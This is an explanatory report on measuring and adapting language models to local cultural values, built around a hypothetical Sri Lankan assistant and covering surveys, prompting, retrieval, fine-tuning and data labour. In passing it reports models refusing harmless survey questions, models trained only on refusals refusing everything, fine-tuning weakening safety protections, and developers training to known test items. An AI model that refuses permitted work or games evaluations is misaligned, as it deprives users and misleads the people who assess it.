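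The researchers also looked for values in the models' decisions by having them rate cover letters. For each of Hofstede's six dimensions, GPT-4o rewrote 100 letters in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the results. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six dimensions, and so did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. A manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter, although Khan and colleagues regard the change of role as trivial. It is harder to justify ratings that change when the model is asked for reasons. The size of that effect ranged from 0.015 for attitudes to hierarchy to 0.770 for long-term versus short-term thinking.

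To test the second assumption, the researchers had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries. They grouped similar countries using all six dimensions, then tried to reproduce the groups with fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the results were little better than chance. The same was true of real national scores, so part of the problem is summing up any culture with so few numbers. A company that finds its model's answers match those of Sri Lankans on hierarchy still doesn't know whether they match on caring for parents.

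Telling models to answer as a typical person from a named country also worked badly. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Using software to optimise the prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap probably comes from the method of comparison, since national averages tend to be close together and a model has to pick a whole number.

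In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. They asked it whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, using pairs drawn from 11 countries. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time when they added a neutral fifth option. This undermines the claim that the model has a settled ranking of nationalities. The forced choices still have some meaning, because an assistant sometimes has to put one option first.

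Khan and colleagues think such tests have some value and accept that the assumptions may hold in particular cases. They recommend that researchers publish their plan before testing, so that researchers can't report only the results they like. They also recommend that someone else then try to overturn the findings.

### How many answers, and which score

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small open-weight models 143 World Values Survey questions. One measure was the squared difference between a model's average answer and a country's, averaged over all the questions. Between pairs of countries, this measure ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

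When a Mistral model explained its reasoning before answering and chose its words with some randomness, it differed from Americans by 0.022, a typical difference between two Western countries. When the same model always chose the most likely next word, the difference rose to 0.188, far more than the difference between Germany and Iran. Most earlier studies collected between one and ten answers per question. Libovický found that this measure needs about 100 answers to give a stable result, and that a measure comparing full distributions of answers needs several hundred.

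Libovický also checked how answers to different questions correlate. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, though plenty of religious people disagree. When the Mistral model came closest to American averages, its answers were much more strongly correlated than people's are. On a measure of how much two patterns of correlation differ, pairs of countries scored between 0.64 and 0.95, while this model scored 1.62 against Americans. A model like this could do well on each question separately and still misjudge a devout Sri Lankan woman who wants to keep her job.

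Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, estimated how often chance and wording drown out the differences between models. They put ten survey questions to twelve models, using 30 versions of the instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they calculated:

(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

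In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the noise was larger than the differences the test is supposed to detect. Changing only the tone moved one model 2.4 units on a map of the world's cultures, about as far as some countries are from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question.

The 42% depends on how Nguyen and Ahmad combine the two kinds of noise. They add them, so if the variation is 0.3 between runs, 0.4 between wordings and 0.6 between models, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.4) / 0.6 = 1.17 and the question fails. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual way to combine them is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.83, and the question passes. The ratio also depends on which models are in the test, since a usable question will fail if all the models happen to agree on it. Some of the ratios for commercial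 models are too low because the researchers couldn't measure all the randomness in those models.

Refusals caused a separate problem. A small Llama model wouldn't answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, wouldn't answer the one on national pride. A tester who counts a refusal as a neutral answer records an opinion the model never expressed.

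The results still support a broad statement about which way models lean, but not a claim that one model is slightly closer to Sri Lanka than another. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in the half that favours self-expression, as earlier studies had found for other models. However, Nguyen and Ahmad tested the models only in English.

### Separating language from nationality

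*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) audits models by asking them for advice instead of survey answers. Jeripity Venkata wrote ten dilemmas, including one about an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 answers for users in ten countries. Two other AI models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

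The prompts came in four forms: in English with no country named, in the local language with no country named, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with the same sentence. Comparing the last two shows what the language does when the stated country stays the same. These are the average scores across the three models for three of the countries:

| Prompt | India | Mexico | Germany |
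|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 3.15 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Local language, country named | 2.93 | 3.52 | 4.15 |
| English, country named | 3.05 | 3.50 | 4.40 |

For Mexico, naming the country lowered the score by half a point, while switching between Spanish and English made almost no difference. Across all the countries, using the local language shifted the models' answers in different directions. Claude's answers became 0.144 points more collectivist, and Gemini's became 0.139 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.094, which could easily be chance.

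These are small effects on a five-point scale. After correction for testing three models, Claude's result is borderline statistically significant and Gemini's is not significant. The AI judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.575), and the judges may score Hindi differently from English. But the same judges scored every model, so a simple bias in their scoring wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini moved in opposite directions. A deployer can't assume that writing to users in Tamil will bring a model's advice closer to Tamil values, or that two models will change in the same way.

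The audit's main finding is much less reliable. Jeripity Venkata reports that the models were 0.76 points more individualist than local people, and that only Japanese users received advice more collectivist than their own values. Both results depend on comparing the dilemmas with World Values Survey questions, but four of the five questions don't measure what Jeripity Venkata says they do.

| Question number | Subject according to the audit | What the survey asks |
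|---|---|---|
| 6 | Religion | How important religion is in your life |
| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| 45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| 71 | Authority | How much confidence you have in the government |
| 75 | Gender roles | How much confidence you have in universities |

IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) catalogue lists the survey's actual question on divorce as number 185. The answers that the audit presents as "local values" on women's careers are therefore opinions about universities. Some countries also have a local score of exactly 1 or 5, which the audit attributes to the limits of the survey's scale, but such a score would require every respondent in the country to have given the same extreme answer.

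GPT-4o's check largely supported the matching of dilemmas to subjects, but it couldn't reveal that the subjects had the wrong question numbers. The error would have been clear from the questionnaire. It doesn't affect the comparison between languages, which doesn't use the survey.

### A sounder test

Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people often act differently from how they say they would. A model's survey answers are no more reliable as a guide to the advice it gives, so the Sri Lankan company should test its assistant mainly with open-ended questions that people actually ask. It can collect these from the interviews it held before launch and, with users' permission, from conversations with names removed. It should test the finished product, including the system instructions and filters.

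Suppose the company chooses 40 questions in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Native speakers write five versions of each question in each language, varying the tone and detail but not the meaning. The model answers each version 20 times, which gives 100 answers per question in each language, or 12,000 in total. If the answers change when a user is curt instead of polite, the company has found a fault without needing a survey.

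The company also needs a human baseline, because no adviser pleases everybody. It could ask Sri Lankan nurses, counsellors and religious teachers to answer the same questions, and mix their answers with the assistant's so that the judges can't tell which is which. If the judges would accept 70% of the human answers for their own families, an assistant at 65% is doing fairly well, but 65% would be poor if they accepted 90% of the human answers.

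The company should choose judges as varied as the people it surveyed, including some who have been seriously ill. The judges don't have to agree, and the company should keep every judgment instead of settling on one verdict.

Because 12,000 answers are too many for people to read, local judges can score a random sample. Ten of the assistant's answers and two human ones per question in each language come to 1,440 answers. If six judges each spend two minutes on every answer, the work takes 288 hours in total and would cost about $4,300 to $8,200 at the hourly rates the Re3Culture researchers paid. An AI judge could score the rest, provided the company first checks that the AI's scores agree with the local judges' in each language.

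Survey questions can still be a useful supplement if the company keeps their official wording when comparing the model with people. The comparison also needs a human baseline. Two random samples of 100 people from the invented district would typically have a Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.08 by chance, so a tester with samples that small shouldn't expect a model to match people more closely than that. The company should also score separately any question on which it has decided not to follow local opinion, such as child marriage, so that the assistant doesn't lose marks for refusing.

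### What a buyer or regulator should ask to see

A bad evaluation often consists of a single figure, such as "92% aligned with Sri Lankan values", and a map that places the model next to the right country. Anyone judging it should ask for the material the figure is based on.

| Ask for | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| The full text and source of every question | Questions that don't measure the value they are supposed to |
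| Results for each wording, scale and order of options | One wording, or only a few answers per question |
| Results for each local language | English only, or machine translation that no native speaker checked |
| Results for each group of local people | Only a national average |
| The number of refusals on each question | Refusals that count as neutral answers or disappear from the total |
| The exact formula, a margin of error and a second measure | A precise score from one unexplained formula |
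| Scores for local people and for a worldwide average | Nothing to compare the model's score with |
| Who the judges were and how much they disagreed | AI judges alone |
| The product version, its instructions and the test date | A test of the bare model, or of an older version |
| A plan dated before the test, and all the results | Only the subjects on which the model did well |

None of these studies supports a universal pass mark. A regulator can reasonably require the baselines and the full results, and can rerun part of the test with questions the developer hasn't seen. It should keep some of those questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to answer them well without improving its other advice.

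A small buyer, such as a clinic, may not be able to afford any of this. It can still ask the vendor for 50 unselected answers in Tamil and give them to five Tamil-speaking patients to read.

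## Changing a model to fit local values

If local judges reject too many of the assistant's answers, the company can change the model's instructions, give it local documents to draw on, or train it further. Training costs the most and is the hardest to undo. A company that rents its model may be limited to the first two.

### Instructions that name a culture

Cultural prompting takes the least work of these methods. The deployer adds a line to the system instructions, such as "Your users live in Sri Lanka", and runs its tests again. Without such a line, models tend to give answers typical of English-speaking countries. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), about 60% of answers from Google's small Gemma 2 model were closest to American or British ones when the prompt did not specify a culture.

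*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, December 2025) tests how much one line naming a country can change a model's answers. The researchers gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered 50 times with no country named, and 50 times for each of six countries. The researchers then calculated the six Hofstede scores and added up their distances from each country's real scores.

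Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792 (the paper's figure of 31% comes from dividing by the smaller total). This is a fall from about 29 points per score to 22, on scales that run roughly from 0 to 100. The total for the eighth model, Llama 3.1, rose 27%.

Across all eight models, the distance shrank by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but grew by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. Every model that answered for France ended up closer to the American scores than to the French ones. No model matched China well, including the two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These distances are rough because 50 runs of a model are not the matched sample of people that Hofstede's rules require.

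Naming a country in the prompt can also produce a caricature. An assistant in Sri Lanka, for example, might bring up Buddhism and duty to parents when a user asks about a phone contract. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi et al., 2026) measured how much answers differed between countries in four open-weight models, as a percentage of the same differences among real people. When the prompt named only the country, the figure ranged from 184% to 501%. When the researchers gave each simulated person a detailed biography, it fell to between 14% and 59%, so the countries became too alike. This may be partly because the biographies drew on a list of traits that ignored nationality.

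An instruction also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested ten personas on questions about the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. The personas changed the leading models' accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. A small Llama model gained 8 to 13 points, with the largest gain when it answered as a professor, which suggests that the persona made it answer more carefully rather than more like an Igbo person.

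Better-designed instructions help somewhat. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that software that searches for the best wording beat hand-written prompts in most settings. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* combined the answers of several personas per country, built from survey data, and came 10% to 24% closer to people's moral preferences on six of seven models. But *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) found that moving a model along one dimension of values also moved it along another, whether through prompts or changes to the model's internal signals, so a company that asks for more respect for family may also get more religion.

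The Sri Lankan company would therefore do better to tell the model how to behave than to give it a Sri Lankan identity. A tester can check whether the model follows instructions like "Ask who else the decision affects" and "mention brothers as readily as sisters". "Answer as a Sri Lankan" doesn't specify any behavior, so the answers would depend on the model's assumptions about Sri Lankans.

### When users say who they are

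Many users will name their own culture, and a model may then give the answers that people from that culture seem likely to want. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Poli-Bias* (2026) asked models about international conflicts and varied the user's stated nationality. The answers changed by an average of 2 to 4 points on a 15-point scale, but rarely moved consistently towards the user's country. Only Qwen3.5-397B moved towards it by a statistically significant amount. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a user's entire stated identity hardly affected a small Mistral model's answers. They moved by 3.9% of their total error, so the model was about equally inaccurate for all users.

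The language of a prompt can also affect whether a model agrees with the user. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and GPT models sometimes agreed with a user in one language while disagreeing or staying neutral in all the others. Only five prompts had this effect on all three, and for three of those prompts the models agreed in Arabic.

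The company can test for deference by asking the assistant the same question three times, posing as a Buddhist in Kandy, a Muslim in Batticaloa and someone who gives no background. The assistant should base its answers on what people say about their own wishes and families, not on what their religion might suggest about them.

### Local documents at the time of the question

If the assistant lacks local knowledge, the company can supply it through retrieval. Software converts the user's question and each document in a collection into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model the question along with the documents whose numbers are closest to it. The model itself doesn't change, so the company can replace a document on the day a law changes. Retrieval needs a good collection and somebody to maintain it.

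In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Google researchers Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared a purpose-built collection with ordinary web search. Search raised a Gemini model's accuracy on everyday questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the best version of the collection raised it to only 62.9%. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, the model chose Real Madrid without search and Coffee, a club in Addis Ababa, with it.

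Search also made Gemini noticeably more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype, presumably because the web is full of stereotypes. Search didn't make the model's writing seem more local either. Nine people from each of ten countries rated stories set in their own country, and their ratings showed no significant difference between the plain model, the model with the collection and the model with search. This was partly because the model with search sometimes summarised a topic instead of telling a story.

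Retrieval can make answers worse if the documents fit the country but not the situation. In *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model mentioned at least one relevant norm in 81% of its answers to one set of questions, but in 50% or less when it received retrieved norms.

They had more success with a second model that reads the question and writes out the norms that apply. They trained it on 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. On another set of questions, it raised the share from 52% to 77%, and it helped all 14 models they tried it with. Most of that gain needed no training, since an untrained version of the second model already reached 73%. When people scored a sample of the answers, an untrained version with three worked examples did slightly better than the trained one, at 75% against 73%. A small company could copy that version cheaply.

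However, an answer scores higher on this measure for mentioning a norm whether or not the user wanted to hear about it. In the paper's example, a user who asks about sunscreen also gets advice on what to wear. A list of norms can also present one side of a local disagreement as the custom of the country. The Sri Lankan company should therefore use documents mainly for facts, such as which hospitals care for the dying and what the law says about maintaining parents. If it adds its survey results, it should include how opinion is divided.

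### Fine-tuning on local examples

Sometimes a model has the facts and clear instructions but still gives poor advice or writes stiff Tamil. The company can then fine-tune it on questions and answers that local people write.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, which takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers. For a table W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains a tall, thin table B (d rows and r columns) and a short, wide table A (r rows and k columns). The adapted model then uses:

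W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its strength. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. A and B form a small file called an adapter, which the company can remove or swap for another.

The source of the examples matters more than their number. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used software to pick out about 475,000 culture-related examples from a general training set, and fine-tuned a small multilingual model on them. The model's score rose by 0.2 percentage points on social norms and fell by 5.0 on mathematics. In a separate experiment, they kept the whole training set and added labels for culture, place and subject. A model trained with the labels scored 8.0 points higher on norms than one trained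 without them, and no lower on mathematics.

Survey answers are convenient training data because they already exist, but they tend to teach a model the majority's view. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The models' match with real respondents improved by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but their answers varied less between countries. On a measure of this variation, real people scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17 and 32 before training and below 11 afterwards. The match improved partly because the models gave nearly everyone the most common answer. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, found that survey data could also interfere with a model's factual knowledge. Adding encyclopedia passages and short stories about social situations kept the cultures more distinct.

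### LKValues, a Sri Lankan attempt

In July 2026, Muthugala and colleagues published LKValues, which goes all the way from a survey of Sri Lankans to adapted models. They asked 205 online volunteers about 51 candidate values, 15 of them suggested by chatbots, and kept the 40 that more than half of the respondents endorsed. (An earlier section covers the sampling problems.)

Anti-corruption got only 8%, democracy 11% and peace 32%. These figures probably reflect the questions more than the country, where mass protests had driven a president from office in 2022. Muthugala and colleagues caution against reading them as a measure of each value's importance. Although peace and political freedom were cut, both still appear in the keyword list for the next stage, and one of the published test questions is labelled "Peace".

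The training examples came from about 73,000 English-language news items from 2009 to 2023. GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, sorted the items, matched 46,717 of them to a value, and turned these into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how the situation supports a Sri Lankan value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions, and Sri Lankan annotators checked samples.

Every explanation had to be positive. In one example, a university enforces court orders and calls in the police to deal with a student siege, and the model learns to explain that this supports the value of authority. Many Sri Lankans would say that it damages some other value, but the format did not allow that answer.

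The test has 1,000 questions in both languages, 491 adapted from Sinhala school examinations and 509 written by a Gemini model and checked by people. Each gives two statements, and the model must say whether A, B, both or neither is justifiable. These are the main results, as the share of correct answers:

| Model | Overall | English | Sinhala | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 0.610 | 0.729 | 0.491 | 18.2% |
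| Qwen3.5-4B, full fine-tuning | 0.863 | 0.925 | 0.801 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 0.790 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.65% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 0.645 | 0.726 | 0.563 | 13.75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.735 | 1.2% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, original | 0.734 | 0.813 | 0.655 | 0.1% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 0.569 | 0.730 | 0.408 | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, not adapted | 0.953 | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0% |

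Full fine-tuning raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.610 to 0.863, but part of the gain came from putting answers in the required format. Before training, 34.5% of the model's Sinhala answers contained none of the four permitted labels and were counted as errors, whereas after training every answer contained one.

A model also seems able to score about 0.74 on this test by always choosing A. If A were the right answer 74% of the time, such a model would get an accuracy of 0.74 and a macro-F1 score of (2 × 0.74 ÷ 1.74) ÷ 4 = 0.21. Macro-F1 gives the four possible answers equal weight. Both original Qwen models and both LoRA versions had scores close to these in English, and the published error counts show that they leaned heavily towards A. The fully fine-tuned model's accuracy was about 18 points better than always choosing A in English and, if the answer key is the same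 in both languages, 6 points better in Sinhala, while the adapted 9-billion-parameter model was no better.

The same data made Aya-Expanse worse at choosing the right label. Its score fell from 0.734 to 0.569, mostly because it began to answer "neither" when one statement was right. Muthugala and colleagues blame a training recipe that didn't suit the model and a mismatch between the training, which taught it to write explanations, and the test, which required it to choose a label. When the models wrote freely, Sri Lankan raters preferred the adapted Aya to the original, scoring it 8.8 out of 10 against 5.3 in English and 5.4 against 1.8 in Sinhala. A company that ran only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the training.

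Gemma-4-31B, a general Google model not adapted to Sri Lanka, scored 0.953, higher than every adapted model. Three other large general models scored above 0.91. The researchers also compared an instruction to answer as a Sri Lankan with one to use universal values, and these four models' scores differed by at most 3.3 points in either language. The Sri Lankan instruction specified "Sinhalese Buddhist customs", which would be a poor guide to Tamil or Muslim opinion.

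A sample question may explain why it made so little difference. In it, a colleague is spreading false rumours about you, and you must choose between spreading a false rumour in return and speaking to the colleague calmly in private. Hardly anyone in any country would defend the first option, so the test may measure a model's grasp of Sinhala and common morality more than its grasp of local values. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that many of the values in their test are common to other societies, and say they are testing whether models can apply them in Sri Lankan settings. To detect local values, a test needs questions that divide people, such as whether to tell a dying mother her diagnosis.

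LKValues uses Tamil only in its survey. Its training examples and test are in Sinhala and English, so it provides no evidence about how an adapted model would advise a family in Tamil.

### Training on local preferences

Preference training is useful when local people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues showed that the two answers people compare must express different values. If five people each spent two minutes on each of 1,000 pairs, the work would take about 167 hours and cost $2,500 to $4,750 at the rates the Re3Culture researchers paid.

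*We Politely Insist* (2025) used this method to teach a small Llama model taarof, the Persian etiquette in which people politely refuse an offer before accepting it. The researchers trained the model on situations paired with a suitable and an unsuitable reply. Its accuracy in situations that called for taarof rose from 39% to 68%. These figures are labeled in the paper's table as results on the training set, so the model may have partly memorized the answers.

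*Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models learned a community's everyday morality more accurately from its own members' judgments. It also cites a finding that simple preference training can let the majority's preferences override those of minorities.

The mathematics of a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows how this happens. Say a model starts out equally likely to give answer 1 or answer 2, and a share p of raters prefers answer 1. If training runs until it settles, the odds of answer 1 become:

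(p ÷ (1 − p))^(1 ÷ β)

Here β controls how closely the model must stick to its original behaviour, and 0.1 is a common setting. If 55% of raters prefer answer 1, the odds that the model gives that answer are (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^10, or about 7.4 to 1, so it does so 88% of the time. With a two-thirds majority, it gives the answer 99.9% of the time. In practice, training usually stops before the model reaches these percentages, but it moves the model towards them.

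*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how some developers instead start from native speakers' ratings from 1 to 10 and turn them into pairs of better and worse answers. Averaging those ratings first would hide disagreement, as it does in a survey. On questions that divide Sri Lankans, the company should include answers that present both views fairly.

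### Separate models for separate communities

A company could also train one adapter for each community and combine them. Muthugala and colleagues mention a method called Modular Pluralism, which draws on several models that represent different communities instead of averaging the communities into one model. *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks* (2026) points out that running several models for each question multiplies the computation required. Developers therefore sometimes merge the models by combining their weights.

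Merging has its own drawbacks. In *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026), which did not study culture, performance fell as the researchers merged more adapters. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that methods for merging whole models don't carry over directly to LoRA adapters. Merging may also blur the differences that the company trained the adapters to preserve.

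Switching between adapters avoids that problem but requires the company to decide which community a user belongs to. Most Sri Lankan Muslims speak Tamil, so language doesn't reliably distinguish them from Tamils, and guessing from a name would be worse. Unless users choose a version themselves, this expensive method builds a stereotype into the product.

### Keeping the safeguards

Before adapting a model, the company should find out how well the model's protections already work in users' languages. The review *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, February 2026) concludes that these protections weaken in languages with little training data and in messages that mix languages, as many South Asians' messages do. It also reports that answers can pass a standard check for abusive language and still strike local people as harmful. Corrections that developers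 make in English often don't carry over to other languages, including Tamil. But training on local people's preferences reduced culturally harmful answers without making the models less useful.

Adapting a model can further weaken its protections. Fine-tuning can make it more willing to help with dangerous requests even if none of the training examples is harmful, and an instruction to respect tradition may lead it to treat a forced marriage as acceptable. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes preference training meant to reduce cultural harm. The training data included about 6,700 safe questions with answers, a sensible precaution because a model trained only on refusals may start refusing everything.

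The company should run the same safety test on the original and the adapted product, with the final instructions and documents in place. The test should be in Sinhala, Tamil and English, in mixtures of them, and in Sinhala and Tamil typed in Latin letters. It should include:

- requests that the assistant must refuse, such as help with a forced marriage or with reporting a gay son to the police
- similar but harmless requests, such as a question about the marriage law, to detect needless refusals
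- medical emergencies and messages from people who may harm themselves
- ordinary facts and arithmetic, since cultural training can damage these too

Native speakers should read every answer that became less safe, because an average can hide a serious failure behind many small improvements. Even a product that passes these tests may be unsafe. If none of 300 randomly chosen test requests produces a dangerous answer, the true failure rate for such requests could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300, at 95% confidence), so the company should test the most dangerous subjects more heavily. If a protection has weakened, the company should go back to the earlier version.

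### Choosing a method for the Sri Lankan assistant

The company should first try its 40 test questions on several general models, since in LKValues the choice of model mattered more than any adaptation. If the best model still falls short, the remedy depends on what the judges disliked.

| Fault | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Wrong facts about hospitals, law or customs | Local documents |
| Advice that ignores the family or takes one side | Instructions about conduct, then fine-tuning on local examples |
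| Poor Sinhala or Tamil | Another model, then fine-tuning on text by native speakers |
| Acceptable answers that local people consistently find worse than others | Preference training |
| Households that want opposite defaults | A setting that users control |

The company should use the cheapest method that fixes the fault, and keep the change only if it passes two checks. Judges from each group and language, who are not told which answers are new, must find the new answers at least as good as the old ones, and the model must do no worse on the safety test. For the question about the diagnosis, a few lines of instructions and a page on local hospitals may well be enough. If the assistant's Tamil is still poor after that, the company should pay for Tamil examples before it spends more on Sinhala.

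## How local participation changes the product

When a company pays Tamil speakers to write examples for its assistant, they contribute labour and language. The assistant is more likely to reflect their values as well if they, rather than the company, decide what a good example looks like.

### From labelling to a veto

People who label data according to someone else's rules have the least power. Sama, a company with large offices in Nairobi, hired Kenyans to sort passages about violence and sexual abuse into categories set by its client, OpenAI. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and that their labels helped OpenAI build a safety filter for ChatGPT.

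Even this role can disappear when a client leaves. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, the company was liquidating and blaming lawsuits. Kenyan workers have organised through the Data Labelers Association, which Koebler (2026) describes in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. More than 100 former outsourced workers are also demanding accountability for conditions they call exploitative, Nabiswa writes in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. Better conditions alone wouldn't give workers a say over the categories.

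When a company consults people, it asks what they want but makes the decision itself. OpenAI did this in its pilot studies for the Model Spec.

Contributors to Aya, a project that the Canadian company Cohere started in 2023, could choose their own subjects, which labellers rarely can. About 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries wrote or corrected around 200,000 questions and answers in 65 languages, including Sinhala and Tamil. Cohere published the collection for anyone to use and has continued to release Aya models, but the company decides how to train them and on what terms others may use them.

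In joint design, local people also help decide what the work is for. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in India. Community members and health experts decided together what to ask the chatbots and how to judge the answers. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers founded in 2019, goes further because no outside company sets its aims. Its members choose the languages and tasks, gather the text, train the models and share authorship. By 2020 they had published translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and the network now also runs a hub that funds language data.

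Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built speech recognition using some 300 hours of Māori speech that about 2,500 people recorded for it in ten days in 2018. It controls the recordings but regards itself as their guardian, not their owner. Under its licence, anyone who wants to use them must ask, and the use must benefit Māori. The licence doesn't cover recordings that Te Hiku doesn't hold, so Te Hiku could only protest after OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio gathered elsewhere.

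Local participants can rarely veto a whole product but more often can veto single answers, and those who can are usually professionals. At one Indian eye hospital, doctors check every chatbot message before the patient receives it, while patients have no similar power.

### Why labour alone need not carry local values

A developer could hire a thousand Sri Lankans to rate answers and still end up with a model that reflects the developer's values. Suppose the rating guidelines define good advice as leaving decisions to the individual. Five Tamil raters all think a daughter should talk to her siblings before she gives up her job, but they follow the guidelines and choose the reply that begins "Only you can decide." Their ratings then enter the training data as unanimous Tamil support for an answer that none of them would give.

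OpenAI was open about working this way in 2022, when it described how it had trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote, "We are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" (quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and chose raters partly for how well they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, so people with different values were less likely to be hired.

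The same paper calls this the "extension" model, because raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could read. In one of the other two models, raters give evidence about something the designers don't know, and in the other, they have authority to decide what the system should do. Extension is reasonable for checking whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine, but for local values, raters need one of the other two roles.

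Pay can also discourage people from saying what they think. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes workers in poorer countries who suppress their own views and guess what the client wants, because the client may refuse to pay for a "wrong" answer. Raters may then agree closely only because they all guessed alike. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) adds that small groups of researchers and AI practitioners usually write the instructions, and that others treat the instructions as beyond dispute.

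Even careful projects face this problem. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety across cultures, had three bilingual people who had lived in the place concerned rate each answer, and required them to consult written standards in borderline cases. The standards make ratings easier to compare, but borderline cases are also where a rater's own judgment could add most. The Sri Lankan company should ask raters for their own views before showing them guidelines, pay them regardless of their answers, and let them challenge a guideline.

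### Eight projects and the people who made them work

Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent account of local people's part in AI products in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*. They studied eight projects in seven countries and 18 languages. In June and July 2025 they interviewed ten AI developers and seven domain experts, people who knew the field and worked closely with its users. They also read papers and other documents about each project, and asked participants to correct a summary of seven to nine pages.

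| Project | What it does | Where | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| VetBot | Advises farmers about animals | India | Under 500 users |
| FarmerChat | Advises farmers about crops | Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Nigeria | 15,000 farmers |
| PROMPTS | Answers mothers' text messages | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria | 350,000 women |
| CataractBot | Answers eye patients' questions | India | 2,000 patients |
| ASHABot | Answers community health workers' questions | India | 5,000 workers |
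| ReadAI (a pseudonym) | Assesses children's reading | Colombia, India | 5,000 children |
| Shiksha Copilot | Drafts lesson plans | India | 1,100 teachers |
| LegalTranslateAI (a pseudonym) | Translates court judgments | Bangladesh, India | 120,000 judgments |

Six factors shaped all these products:

- **Language.** VetBot didn't recognise some Tamil dialect words, such as those for "fever". After adding words one at a time became unmanageable, the team asked farmers to use standard Tamil.
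- **Institution.** FarmerChat's advice had to match that of the local agriculture department.
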